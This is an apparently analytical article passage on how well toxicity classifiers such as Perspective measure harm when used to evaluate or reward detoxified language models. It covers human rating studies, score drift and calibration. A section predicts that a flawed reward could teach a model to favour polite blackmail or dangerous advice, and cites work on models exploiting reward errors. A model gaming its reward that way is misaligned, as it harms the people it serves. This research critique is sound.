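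Even within Perspective's intended scope, the labels don't match the definition of toxicity. Jigsaw's public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave the discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the annotation scheme accepted either condition alone. A crude joke that everyone enjoys, or a polite account of an operation gruesome enough to drive readers away, would count as toxic under the scheme but not under the definition.

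This matters for construct validity, which is how well a measure captures the concept it is said to measure. Hartmann and colleagues also question whether toxicity drives people away at all. They cite a 2025 field experiment by George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and others, in which people spent less time on social media when researchers removed toxic content from their feeds. Some people may leave because of abuse while others stay to watch or join in, so a single score can't describe the effect on everyone.

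The gap widens when researchers use toxicity scores to measure something other than toxicity. Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022), in *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, applied a classifier to 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress and reported a 23% rise in incivility over a decade. Hartmann and colleagues list this work among studies that used Perspective's toxicity score without discussing whether toxicity and incivility are the same.

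In 2025, Bryan Gervais, Connor Dye and Amber Chin tested whether Perspective's scores could replace human judgements of incivility in congressional tweets. Hartmann and colleagues report that the best F1 score at any threshold was 0.33. If precision and recall were equal, this would mean that two thirds of the flagged tweets were civil and that Perspective missed two thirds of the uncivil ones. If a fifth of the tweets were uncivil, flagging every tweet would give the same F1 score, with a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1.

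A weak measure can still reveal a trend if its errors stay the same over time. This result therefore doesn't refute the reported rise in incivility, but it does mean that the rise needs support from human judgements. Researchers still use Perspective to study politics. For example, Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) used it to measure toxicity between partisans on X during the 2024 US presidential election.

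### Hate speech in a random sample of tweets

Benchmarks usually contain far more hate speech than ordinary conversation. To measure performance under realistic conditions, Tonneau and colleagues randomly sampled 240,000 tweets posted on September 21, 2022, with 20,000 in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. Three annotators labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. On average, only 0.7% were hateful.

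The researchers tested Perspective's identity attack score, popular open classifiers from Hugging Face and two language models asked to judge each tweet. They measured average precision, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds. The mean across classifiers, languages and countries was 87.2% on HateCheck and its successor *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

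Part of that drop occurs because hate speech is rare in real tweets. Average precision for random guessing is roughly the share of hateful texts, which is 69% for the English HateCheck but only 0.4% for the random English tweets. Perspective scored 95.1% on HateCheck and 10.1% on the tweets, so it was about 25 times better than guessing on the tweets. But if moderators had reviewed the 1% of tweets that the best classifier scored highest, they would have found only 20% to 40% of the hate speech in most languages and countries. A perfect classifier would have placed all of it in that 1% almost everywhere.

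Offensive tweets that weren't hateful made up about a third of the top 50 on average, and in English they outnumbered hateful ones. The hateful tweets the classifiers missed were disproportionately about politics and gender. Tonneau and colleagues found that performance depended less on the amount of academic training data in a language than on whether the data covered the groups people attacked in that language.

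Some of the misses occur because definitions of hate differ. Tonneau and colleagues label "Greens are vermin" as hateful because they count political groups as possible targets, but Röttger and colleagues label "Death to all capitalists" as not hateful because capitalists aren't a protected group. A classifier that follows one definition will make mistakes when judged by the other.

The two language models did worse than Perspective. On random English tweets, average precision was 4.6% for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.5% for Cohere's Aya 23. But the researchers tried only one prompt, and both are 8-billion-parameter models from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to current models. On *SASS*, even GPT-3 had an F1 score of 0.61 after seeing a few examples, far above Perspective's 0.08.

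Guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, are language models that check text against a written policy. A developer can add a rule against dangerous medical advice to the policy, which is a more direct way to cover that harm than retraining a toxicity classifier. Hartmann and colleagues point out that whoever writes the policy then decides what counts as harm. They don't test how accurately guard models apply their policies.

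### What a reward with these gaps teaches

Under the formula for the ideal trained model, if a harmful continuation and a harmless one get the same reward, training doesn't change their relative odds. If the classifier gave all the stories the same score, the doctor would still be a man in 95% of them. As training removes text with higher toxicity scores, the missed harm and the harmless text both make up a larger share of the outputs, as polite hostility did in the four-type example.

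A harmful sentence can also score as less toxic than a harmless one, which is worse than the two scoring equally. In *SASS*, the blackmail sentence scored 0.116, while a neutral remark about someone's very long hair scored 0.167. With 1 minus the toxicity score as the reward, training would favour the blackmail. If both sentences were possible continuations of one prompt, training would multiply the odds of the blackmail relative to the remark about hair by 1.3 at β = 0.2 and by 2.8 at β = 0.05.

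The reward could also favour dangerous advice over a blunt warning. "Don't be stupid, that could kill you" would probably get a higher toxicity score than a friendly assurance that there is nothing to worry about.

These are predictions, and the evidence for them is uneven. The studies of HateCheck, ToxiGen, *SASS* and random tweets show that classifiers miss harmful text, but none of them involved training a language model against those classifiers. Egashira and colleagues showed that a model can learn to exploit a systematic error in its reward, but they tested this on arithmetic. None of these experiments measured whether polite hostility or bad advice becomes more common when a toxicity classifier supplies the reward.

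Harm that the classifier misses might even become less common. The formula treats every continuation separately, but training changes parameters that affect many kinds of text at once. A model that learns to avoid open abuse might become less hostile in general, including in ways the classifier can't detect, or it might stay hostile and only stop swearing. Either outcome would lower the toxicity score.

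## Do people judge the trained model to be less toxic?

People who read a model's outputs can often tell whether it has become less hostile or has only stopped swearing. Welbl and colleagues compared human toxicity ratings with Perspective's scores. Part of their result supports the classifier, since the average human rating fell when the average Perspective score did.

### Average ratings

The researchers turned to human raters because their model's automated toxicity scores were already close to zero. With both filters and PPLM combined, its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was 0.01, compared with 0.44 for the unmodified model. At that level, they couldn't tell whether a further improvement in the score would mean anything.

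For each of eight versions of the model, the researchers selected 300 continuations of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Each continuation was at most 100 tokens long and ended with a complete sentence. At least three people from a pool of 49 annotators labelled each one "very toxic", "toxic", "not toxic" or "not sure", the same labels that Perspective's annotators had used. They rated only the continuation but took the prompt into account. For example, after "Poor people don't deserve to live", the continuation "in nice houses" is toxic and "in squalor" isn't. The researchers then dropped the "not sure" answers, counted both toxic labels as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, and averaged the scores.

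A random sample would have contained very few high-scoring texts, so the researchers drew 15% of each sample from texts whose prompt and continuation together scored above 0.75, and another 15% from those that scored between 0.5 and 0.75. They then weighted the ratings so that the averages reflected the model's ordinary output.

Versions with a lower average Perspective score generally had a lower average human rating. This is good evidence that filtering and steering removed real toxicity. It also partly answers the worry about polite hostility, because the annotators read texts from the whole range of scores, including the lowest. But only about 105 texts per version came from the lowest quarter of the scale, where most of a detoxified model's output lies. Even if the annotators had found none of those toxic, the true rate of toxic texts in that quarter could have been as high as 3%. The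 annotators also used Perspective's definition of toxicity, so they had no reason to mark bad medical advice as toxic.

The annotators noticed little loss of quality. For every version, they found at least 97% of the texts comprehensible and between 89% and 96% consistent with the prompt's topic and style. The crowd workers in Xu and colleagues' study, by contrast, had found most of GeDi's continuations less relevant than GPT-2's.

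To measure how far the annotators agreed with each other, Welbl and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 if the annotators always agree and 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance. Across all versions it was 0.48, so the annotators disagreed about half as much as they would have if their ratings had been shuffled among the texts. Other studies of toxicity found similar agreement.

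### High scores after detoxification

When the unmodified model's outputs scored above 0.75 on Perspective, people often agreed that they were toxic. As the methods get stronger, the average human rating of outputs above this threshold drops almost to zero, according to the summary by Welbl and colleagues, while their average Perspective score stays around 0.85.

Averages can agree even when high scores no longer reliably indicate toxicity. Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts. The classifier gives 0.85 to every toxic text and to a few harmless ones that contain identity terms, and 0.05 to the rest.

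| | Toxic, score 0.85 | Harmless, score 0.85 | Harmless, score 0.05 | Average human rating | Average classifier score | Toxic share of high scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 10 | 890 | 0.100 | 0.138 | 91% |
| After | 3 | 7 | 990 | 0.003 | 0.058 | 30% |

Both averages fall because the 97 toxic texts that disappeared had raised them. The classifier hasn't changed, and it makes slightly fewer mistakes than before, but so little toxic text remains that its mistakes now outnumber its correct detections. If the developer keeps lowering the score, 70% of the remaining improvement can come only from removing harmless text. Welbl and colleagues likewise doubt that further reductions in high scores would make their models less toxic to human readers.

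The word "gay" shows the same shift in their data. For the unmodified model, it appeared in 0.7% of all outputs and 4.1% of those scoring above 0.5, and the strictest filtering raised the second share to 30.2%. The corresponding share for "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. These shares can rise without the model using the words more often. The share for "gay" would go from 4.1% to 30.2% if the number of flagged texts containing it stayed the same and the total number of flagged texts fell by 86%. When one of the researchers read 50 of these flagged texts at random, 32% seemed to be false positives, 34% were toxic and 34% were unclear.

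Welbl and colleagues also measured how well Perspective ranked texts within a band of scores. Among continuations of toxic prompts that scored above 0.75, the correlation between score and human rating was 0.65 for the unmodified model and 0.13 after the strictest filtering of training data. For non-toxic prompts, it fell from −0.11 to −0.33. Each figure is probably based on a few dozen texts at most, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size. When the researchers combined all three methods, only three texts were left in the top band.

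The correlations over all scores use more texts and show a less clear pattern. The second column below is for the BERT classifier that the researchers used to filter outputs.

| Version of the model | Perspective | BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Training data filtered with Perspective | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Outputs filtered with BERT | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Both filters | 0.17 | 0.43 |
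| PPLM only | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Both filters and PPLM | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Using a classifier as a filter doesn't always lower its correlation. Filtering with Perspective lowered Perspective's correlation, but filtering with BERT left BERT's intact and lowered Perspective's. The sampling may explain this. The researchers deliberately included many texts with high Perspective scores, and after the BERT filter those are mostly texts on which the two classifiers disagree. The PPLM results also don't fit a simple pattern in which using a classifier lowers its correlation.

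### Prompts in two dialects

The human ratings seemed to contradict the gap between dialects in Perspective's scores. After the strictest filtering, the toxicity probability based on Perspective was 0.22 for prompts in African-American English and 0.14 for prompts in White-aligned English, but the average human ratings were 0.02 and 0.04. Welbl and colleagues conclude that the automated gap was misleading.

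The human study is too small to show whether people judge the trained model to be less toxic. It had 100 continuations per dialect, and the standard errors were 0.03 and 0.04, so the difference of 0.02 has a standard error of 0.05. Toxicity probability also covers 25 continuations per prompt, while the human figure averages over single continuations. If every prompt carried the same risk, probabilities of 0.22 and 0.14 would mean that about 1.0% and 0.6% of single continuations scored above 0.5. A study of 100 texts could not detect a gap that small. If the risk were concentrated entirely in a few prompts, the gap could be as large as eight percentage points, which is still less than two standard errors.

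Perspective's gap may well be an error, given how it treats this dialect elsewhere, but these ratings neither confirm nor refute it.

### People's verdict on AURA

The averages also agree in a human study of AURA, a method that Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, developed at Apple. It looks at each neuron (a small computing unit) in a language model and measures how well the neuron's activity separates toxic comments from harmless ones. It then multiplies the neuron's output by

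1 − 2 · (AUC − 0.5)

A neuron with an AUC of 0.75 keeps half its output, while a neuron that is no better than chance keeps all of it. The model is not trained further. Suau and colleagues used Jigsaw's data to find the neurons and graded the results with an open classifier also trained on Jigsaw's data, so human ratings were a valuable check.

Each of seven models continued 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic prompts with and without AURA. Five annotators from a pool of 108 compared each pair of continuations. They chose which was less toxic and which was more coherent, or said there was no difference. In the table, the toxicity probability comes from the classifier, and the last three columns come from the annotators.

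| Model | Toxicity probability before | After | AURA less toxic | Original less toxic | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.382 | 0.289 | 28% | 23% | 49% |
| MPT-30B | 0.392 | 0.240 | 31% | 13% | 56% |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 | 0.243 | 34% | 15% | 51% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.379 | 0.218 | 37% | 10% | 53% |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.187 | 36% | 12% | 52% |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.180 | 44% | 10% | 46% |
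| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.173 | 37% | 12% | 51% |

The classifier and the annotators rank the models similarly. The rank correlation between the relative fall in toxicity probability and the annotators' net preference for AURA is 0.79, and GPT-2 XL comes last in both rankings.

Suau and colleagues' study measured how often annotators preferred one text to the other, and about half the time they saw no difference. It didn't measure how toxic the texts were, so it can't show that annotators found AURA's continuations about half as toxic, as the paper says. The paper's significance test only checks whether the three answers were equally common, and the large number of ties is enough to make the result significant. If we compare only the two preferences, GPT-2 XL's 28 against 23 is well within the range of chance, but the other six models show a clear improvement.

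However, the annotators found the original more coherent in 32% of pairs on average, and AURA's version more coherent in 14%. For Llama 2, the figures were 50% and 7%, although its accuracy on common-sense questions had hardly changed.

### A competition with human and automated grades

In 2024, teams competed to rewrite toxic sentences in nine languages without changing their meaning. The organisers graded the rewrites with a classifier, then asked people to judge some of them. In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025) tested automated measures on 16,600 of the human-rated pairs, each an original and its rewrite. Native speakers had seen each pair in random order and said which sentence was more toxic, or that neither was. The classifier gave the probability that the rewrite was neutral.

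One team, SmurfCat, had its model write several versions of each sentence and chose among them using the competition's own measures of toxicity and meaning, which is a mild form of optimisation against the grader. The organisers also had human rewrites for comparison. Higher numbers are better in both halves of the table, but the halves use different scales, so only comparisons within each half are meaningful.

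| Language | Classifier: SmurfCat | Classifier: human-written | People: SmurfCat | People: human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.934 | 0.864 | 0.973 | 0.970 |
| Spanish | 0.959 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.901 |
| German | 0.921 | 0.809 | 0.856 | 0.863 |
| Arabic | 0.921 | 0.795 | 0.918 | 0.941 |
| Chinese | 0.529 | 0.266 | 0.773 | 0.963 |

In all five languages, the classifier preferred SmurfCat's rewrites to the human-written ones. The native speakers did not. Their ratings cover 100 sentences per language, so differences of 0.03 or less could be chance, but in Chinese they clearly preferred the human-written versions. (The Chinese classifier scores are hardly usable, since they imply that most of the human-written rewrites are still toxic.)

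Selection against the classifier may explain part of this gap, but it can't explain all of it. The highest classifier score in English, 0.969, went to a team that only prompted Llama 3 with a few examples. That team came 17th of 21 entries when humans judged toxicity, although most entries were close together. The classifier seems to overrate some machine-written text even when nobody has optimised for its score.

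Protasov and colleagues propose a measure that gives a rewrite no points if the classifier scores it as more toxic than the original, and full points if it scores at least as neutral as the human-written version. This measure agreed better with native speakers' judgments than the plain classifier score did in every language except English. It needs a human-written answer for every test sentence, which is feasible for rewriting but harder for a model that continues prompts freely, because many different continuations would be acceptable.

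### Models trained on a classifier's reward

Neither AURA nor any of the methods that Welbl's annotators judged used reinforcement learning, but one entry in the competition did. Najafi, Tavan and Colreavy (2024), in *Marsan at PAN 2024 TextDetox*, first trained a version of Mistral-7B on toxic sentences paired with neutral rewrites. They then trained it further with PPO, using the non-toxic logit of the organisers' toxicity classifier as the reward, along with a KL penalty.

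A model trained on a classifier's reward can do well by human judgement. People gave its English rewrites 0.89 out of 1 for low toxicity, meaning and fluency combined, about the same as human-written rewrites. For low toxicity alone, its rewrites scored 0.955, against 0.970 for the human-written ones.

People rated only the final model, so how much the reward contributed is unknown. Najafi and colleagues used only automated measures to compare the versions before and after PPO. On the development set, the English toxicity measure rose from 0.796 to 0.808, and the Russian one stayed at 0.80. Because the classifier's score changed so little, the study is a weak test of what happens when training optimizes that score heavily. The first stage of training, on human-written examples, may account for most of the final model's performance.

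Lu and colleagues tested Quark more directly by having people compare its outputs with those of other models. This comparison can show which model people find less toxic, but not whether the trained model's remaining high scores are mistakes. Checking that requires raters to read a sample chosen by score, as Welbl's annotators did.

Newer work doesn't settle the question. *Text Detoxification* reports that its reward-trained models beat human-written rewrites on a combined automated score. But SmurfCat also beat human-written rewrites on classifier scores, and readers saw no such advantage. In *CausalDetox* (2026), human raters each judge 60 outputs without knowing which model wrote them, but the method intervenes on parts of the model called attention heads and doesn't use a classifier's score as a reward.

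### Which people set the standard?

"People judged it less toxic" can mean different things, partly because researchers give raters different instructions. Suau and colleagues asked which text contained more rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language. *CausalDetox* lists hate speech, slurs, threats and language that demeans people for their identity, among other things, but doesn't mention ordinary rudeness. A rater could reasonably call "Whoever wrote this editorial is a fool" toxic under the first instruction but not the second. When raters are unsure, *CausalDetox* tells them to go with their first impression, whereas Welbl and colleagues told theirs to answer "not sure" and then discarded those answers.

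Even with the same instructions, Welbl's annotators interpreted some cases differently. They were unsure whether toxicity included sarcasm, neutral reports of war and crime, or quotations of toxic text by someone who disagrees with it. They also found discriminatory political opinions and rudeness towards Nazis hard to judge. Reclaimed slurs were difficult because the "speaker" was a language model.

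One response is to treat disagreement as noise. If each rating is the true toxicity plus a random error, more raters will give a better estimate. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k ratings from the reliability r of a single one:

k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

If we take the alpha of 0.48 as a rough value for r, the average of three ratings has a reliability of 0.73, and the average of ten has 0.90. Averaging helps with errors caused by inattention or haste, but it requires more people to read abuse. In a survey during the study by Welbl and colleagues, 62% of annotators said at least once that the task affected their well-being more than similar work without toxic text.

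The other response is that some disagreement is part of what the researcher should measure. If half the raters think quoting a slur to condemn it is toxic and half don't, a thousand ratings will give a precise average of 0.5, which describes nobody's opinion.

The choice matters most when raters' judgments differ by group. Suppose a fifth of the raters belong to a group that a model insults. Everyone recognises open insults, but only members of the group recognise certain veiled ones. In 100 outputs, the number of open insults falls from 10 before training to 2 afterwards, while the number of veiled insults rises from 5 to 11.

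| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all raters | 0.110 | 0.042 | −62% |
| Average over members of the group | 0.150 | 0.130 | −13% |

Both rows are correct averages of honest ratings. If three raters were chosen at random for each text, about half the texts would have no rater from the group, and a majority vote would usually label the veiled insults harmless.

Raters' background and beliefs affect their ratings. Sap and colleagues' experiment on tweets showed that information about dialect can change how raters judge a tweet. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Maarten Sap and others found that raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to find anti-Black language toxic and more likely to find African-American English toxic. Aida Davani and others reported in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (2023) that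 social stereotypes influence annotators' labels and are reflected in a classifier's errors. Averaging the ratings can't remove such an influence if most raters share it.

To keep more of this information than a single average does, researchers can count a text as toxic if any rater says so, an alternative that Welbl and colleagues mention. If each of three raters independently has a 20% chance of calling a text toxic, a majority will do so about 10% of the time, but at least one will do so about 49% of the time. The any-rater rule protects small groups better, but it also lets one careless rating label a text toxic.

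DICES, a 2023 dataset of chatbot conversations, keeps many individual safety ratings for each conversation, along with the raters' demographic details, so researchers can check whether raters disagree more between groups than within them. Jury learning, a 2022 method, trains a model to predict how each annotator would label a text. The developer chooses the make-up of a jury, for instance by reserving half the seats for members of the group the text is about, and the predicted votes decide the label. This makes it explicit whose judgments count. But the votes are a model's predictions, so a developer who uses them as a reward is again training against an automated judge.

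## Does the score keep its meaning over time?

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often compare classifier scores from different months or years instead. This comparison assumes that the same text would get the same score both times, which is different from assuming that the scores are accurate. If a bathroom scale reads two kilos heavy and somebody repairs it halfway through a diet, the scale becomes more accurate, but the measured weight loss is two kilos too high.

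Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly. It announced some updates in an online group, but warned that it couldn't announce them all. Users had no way to call an older version.

### The same texts, scored twice

To measure how these updates affected published results, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The original scores date from 2020 or earlier. The number of toxic prompts fell 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676. (The paper says 49%, which doesn't match its own counts.) About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. Gehman and colleagues had sampled 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, but after the rescoring the top quarter held 5,228 and the bottom quarter held 48,600.

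The largest changes look like corrections. A sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. A prompt containing the word "bullshitters" rose from 0.10 to 0.78. These extreme cases don't show whether the typical change was an improvement. Updates can also make a classifier worse. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, cites the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which a moderation model loses older abilities as it adapts to new policies. But even an update that only corrected mistakes would mean that scores from 2020 and 2023 can't be compared.

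The update also changed which prompts count as toxic, and the test reports results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. Suppose the old version labels 20 prompts toxic and 80 non-toxic. Ten of the toxic prompts lead to an expected maximum toxicity of 0.8. The other ten are harmless sentences that the old version misjudged, and they lead to 0.5. The non-toxic prompts lead to 0.3. The averages are 0.65 for the toxic group and 0.30 for the non-toxic group. If the new version moves the ten misjudged prompts to the non-toxic group, the averages rise to 0.80 and 0.32, although the language model's outputs are the same.

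Many researchers scored their models' outputs with the current version of Perspective but kept the 2020 scores for the prompts. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this made models look less toxic than when the prompts were rescored too, especially on toxic prompts.

### Rankings and copied baselines

An update to Perspective can change how models rank if it changes some models' scores more than others. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a Stanford benchmark that was then about six months old. HELM adds new models over time, and it had scored each one only once, when it joined. Its main toxicity metric is the fraction of outputs that Perspective classifies as toxic. On toxic prompts, this fraction changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 0.107 to 0.090, which moved it from 35th place to 23rd. Another OpenAI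 model, text-davinci-002, stayed at 0.101 but dropped three places because others had moved past it.

Many of these models had very similar scores, so a small change in score could move a model several places in the ranking. The least toxic models hardly moved. Most of them came from Cohere, where the researchers worked. The ranking could therefore separate the best models from the worst, but it could not reliably order those in the middle.

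The changes were larger for UDDIA, a 2022 method that adjusts a model's output during generation. Its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text months after publication. They found no announcement from Jigsaw that could explain the drop.

Now imagine a later paper that copies the 33.2% as its baseline and tests a new method whose outputs are exactly as toxic as UDDIA's. The new outputs would score 23.6%, and the paper would report a 29% reduction in toxicity. In general, if s₁ is the average score from the old version of the classifier and s₂ the average from the new one, a comparison with a copied baseline gives

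s₂(new) − s₁(baseline) = [s₂(new) − s₂(baseline)] + [s₂(baseline) − s₁(baseline)]

The first bracket is the real comparison under one version of the classifier. The second is the drift between versions, which is unrelated to the new method.

UDDIA seems to have benefited from this. Its paper copied the baseline scores from a 2021 paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything together, UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity was worse relative to the other methods than in the original paper. Its relative position on two other metrics hardly changed.

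Mixing versions can also hide an improvement, if the score for the base model is new and the score for the trained model is old. This may have happened in *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations*, which combines separate measurements of GPT-2 and PPO. PPO's improvement appears to be 0.167 there, compared with 0.309 in the original table by Lu and colleagues. (Changes in Perspective may be only part of the reason, since the two papers may also have generated their text differently.)

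The remedy is to rescore old outputs along with new ones, which is possible only if the earlier researchers released them. Pozzobon and colleagues advise treating scores for unreleased outputs as outdated and ask researchers to publish the date of scoring.

### What does a score of 0.7 mean?

A toxicity score of 0.7 is intended to mean that about seven out of ten people would call the comment toxic, as VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* explains, but this doesn't specify which people. *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives*, a survey of 17,280 people, found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic.

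The meaning also depends on how common toxic text is. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a collection in which half the texts were toxic. If the real share is p, a score of s corresponds to a probability of

s · p / ( s · p + (1 − s) · (1 − p) )

This assumes that toxic texts get the same range of scores in both collections, and that harmless texts do too. For a score of 0.7, the formula gives:

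| Share of toxic texts | Probability that a text scoring 0.7 is toxic |
|---|---|
| 50% | 70% |
| 20% | 37% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 1% | 2% |

A language model moves down this table during training as the toxic share of its outputs falls. This is one reason Welbl's annotators found so few toxic texts among the high-scoring outputs of heavily detoxified models.

Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) compared scores with human judgements directly in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*. They collected 8.93 million tweets sent to candidates in the 2017 UK general election and took 50 from each of 20 equal bands of Perspective's scale. Five trained annotators labelled all 1,000. A score of 0.7 corresponded to a probability of only about 0.2 that most annotators would call the tweet toxic. The formula gives that result if about 10% of the tweets were toxic,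 but the annotators may also have been stricter than Jigsaw's about what counts. Even these five differed greatly, with one marking 12 of the 1,000 tweets as toxic and another marking 103.

Perspective was much better at ranking the tweets, with an AUC of 0.899, so the researchers could keep its ranking and correct only the scale. They fitted a curve to estimate the share of tweets at each score that annotators found toxic, and replaced the score with that share. On tweets left out of the fitting, this reduced the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label (1 for toxic, 0 for not), from 0.25 to 0.06. Predicting 0.5 for every tweet would also give a Brier score of 0.25. Much of the improvement probably came from predicting lower numbers, since few of the tweets were toxic.

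Such a curve is valid only for one version of the classifier and one kind of text. A developer who fits it on the base model's outputs can't assume it holds for the trained model.

### Thresholds

A toxicity rate, such as the fraction of outputs classified as toxic, also depends on the threshold. RealToxicityPrompts uses 0.5, but Jigsaw said most Perspective users set it between 0.7 and 0.9, according to VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity*. In the election data, one candidate, Ivan Lewis, had two tweets classified as toxic at a threshold of 0.8 and ten at 0.7. The threshold also changed the apparent timing of the abuse. For Diane Abbott, who received 126,000 tweets to Lewis's 3,700, a threshold of 0.8 gave much the same timeline as the recalibrated probabilities.

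The choice of threshold can even affect which of two models looks less toxic, so a researcher who chooses it after seeing the scores can determine the result. Suppose each model writes 1,000 texts. Model A has 40 that score 0.6 and five that score 0.9, while model B has ten that score 0.6 and 15 that score 0.9. All the other texts score close to zero. At a threshold of 0.5, the toxicity rates are 4.5% for A and 2.5% for B, so A looks more toxic. At 0.8, they are 0.5% and 1.5%, so B does.

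Vidgen and colleagues prefer to add up recalibrated probabilities. Fifty tweets with a probability of 0.2 each should include about ten toxic ones, though none would pass a threshold of 0.5. Adding up raw scores would greatly exaggerate the amount of abuse.

Thresholds also make drift more visible. With a threshold of 0.5, an update that lowers a text's score from 0.52 to 0.48 hardly changes the average score, but the text stops counting as toxic. As Vidgen and colleagues understood it, Jigsaw adjusted each new version so that 0.8 remained a useful threshold for moderators, apparently to prevent this problem. The adjustment could keep the threshold useful on Jigsaw's own reference texts, but it couldn't keep individual scores the same.

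### A frozen classifier or a changing service

R4 Target doesn't have this problem, because a developer can download it and keep using the same parameters. The same text will get the same score next year, and an outsider can check a published result.

But a frozen classifier becomes outdated as people invent new slurs and code words. Hartmann and colleagues accept that this justified retraining Perspective, though they object that Jigsaw did it without version numbers or a list of changes. Freezing a classifier also makes its errors permanent. A model that learns to exploit one keeps getting rewarded for it, and later developers who use the same classifier can run into the same error.

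A service that changes might correct an error before many models have exploited it, but this is weak protection, since Lu and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both trained models successfully on Perspective's scores. If the service changes between the tests before and after training, the developer can't tell how much of the difference comes from the update. In the equation ΔS = ΔH + ΔE, an unannounced update changes the error E even if the model's outputs stay the same. Freezing the classifier removes that part of ΔE but not the part that training itself creates, so a perfectly repeatable score can still be misleading.

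Numbered versions would combine the advantages of updating a classifier and keeping it fixed. If the provider keeps old versions available, a developer can score the same outputs with the old and new versions and measure the drift as the difference between the results.

### The end of Perspective

Perspective will close on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw cites advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind, and it isn't offering direct help with moving to another service. After the closure, nobody will be able to score a new model's outputs with Perspective. Comparing a new model with older ones will require the older models' outputs and another classifier to score both sets.

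Between May 22 and August 28, 2026, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets through Perspective to archive its scores. They obtained scores for 5.9 million texts, about 96% of the total. The archive covers RealToxicityPrompts and HateCheck, among others. It contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, which users must get from the original datasets. Because Perspective has no public version numbers, each score is stored with the time of the request instead.

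Researchers can use the archive to measure how a new classifier differs from the Perspective of summer 2026 on the same texts. They can't use it to recover the 2020 version or to score new texts. Someone could train a model to imitate Perspective using the archived scores, but it would also learn Perspective's errors. Hartmann and colleagues recommend the archive only for historical comparison, and have asked Jigsaw to release the models and annotation guidelines.

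### Requirements for a successor

Hartmann and colleagues also set out ten requirements for whatever replaces Perspective:

| Requirement | What the successor should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Give every release a version that papers can cite |
| Validity | State what it measures and where that stops applying |
| Contextuality | Take the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation as input |
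| Uncertainty | Return a score that reflects how far people agree |
| Multilinguality | Report performance separately for each language |
| Independence | Belong to no single company, and never both label training data and grade the resulting models |
| Transparency | Publish the model, its training data and its annotation rules |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity together with affected communities and preserve their disagreements |
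| Accountability | Undergo continuous outside audits and publish the findings and fixes |
| Sustainability | Spread funding so that no single funder can end it by leaving |

The uncertainty requirement would give a score of 0.7 the meaning that Jigsaw originally intended. Some of the other requirements conflict. Taking context into account means collecting personal data about speakers and their targets, as the researchers acknowledge. Publishing the model also lets any developer use it as a reward, and its makers can't stop them from then using it to evaluate the trained model. Nobody has yet built a tool to test these proposed requirements.

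Hartmann and colleagues find that no existing classifier meets both the reproducibility and validity requirements. Detoxify is open, but it was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI's free moderation service has a "latest" setting that may switch to a different model, so silent updates could be a problem there too.

The newest alternatives are mostly open models. ROOST, a non-profit project for open safety tools, launched in Paris in 2025 with $27 million from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others, as Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer* reported. That spreads the funding, though much of it still comes from technology companies. Its collection of models now includes Shieldstral, a classifier for text and images from the French company Mistral, according to ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo*. Another open model, CoPE,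 follows a written policy, as Llama Guard does, and its users can correct mistakes by editing that policy, according to Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*. (Willner co-founded the company that develops it.)

None of these tools keeps Perspective's scale, and switching to one could raise or lower a measured toxicity rate. Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection* (2026) reports that some language models flag too little content as abuse, while others, trained on human feedback to be cautious, flag too much.

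Silent changes are also a problem with editable policies. If a developer adds one sentence to the policy, the same model can give the same text a different label. Repeating a result therefore requires a record of the exact policy, settings and model version.

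## Does a second automated judge make the check independent?

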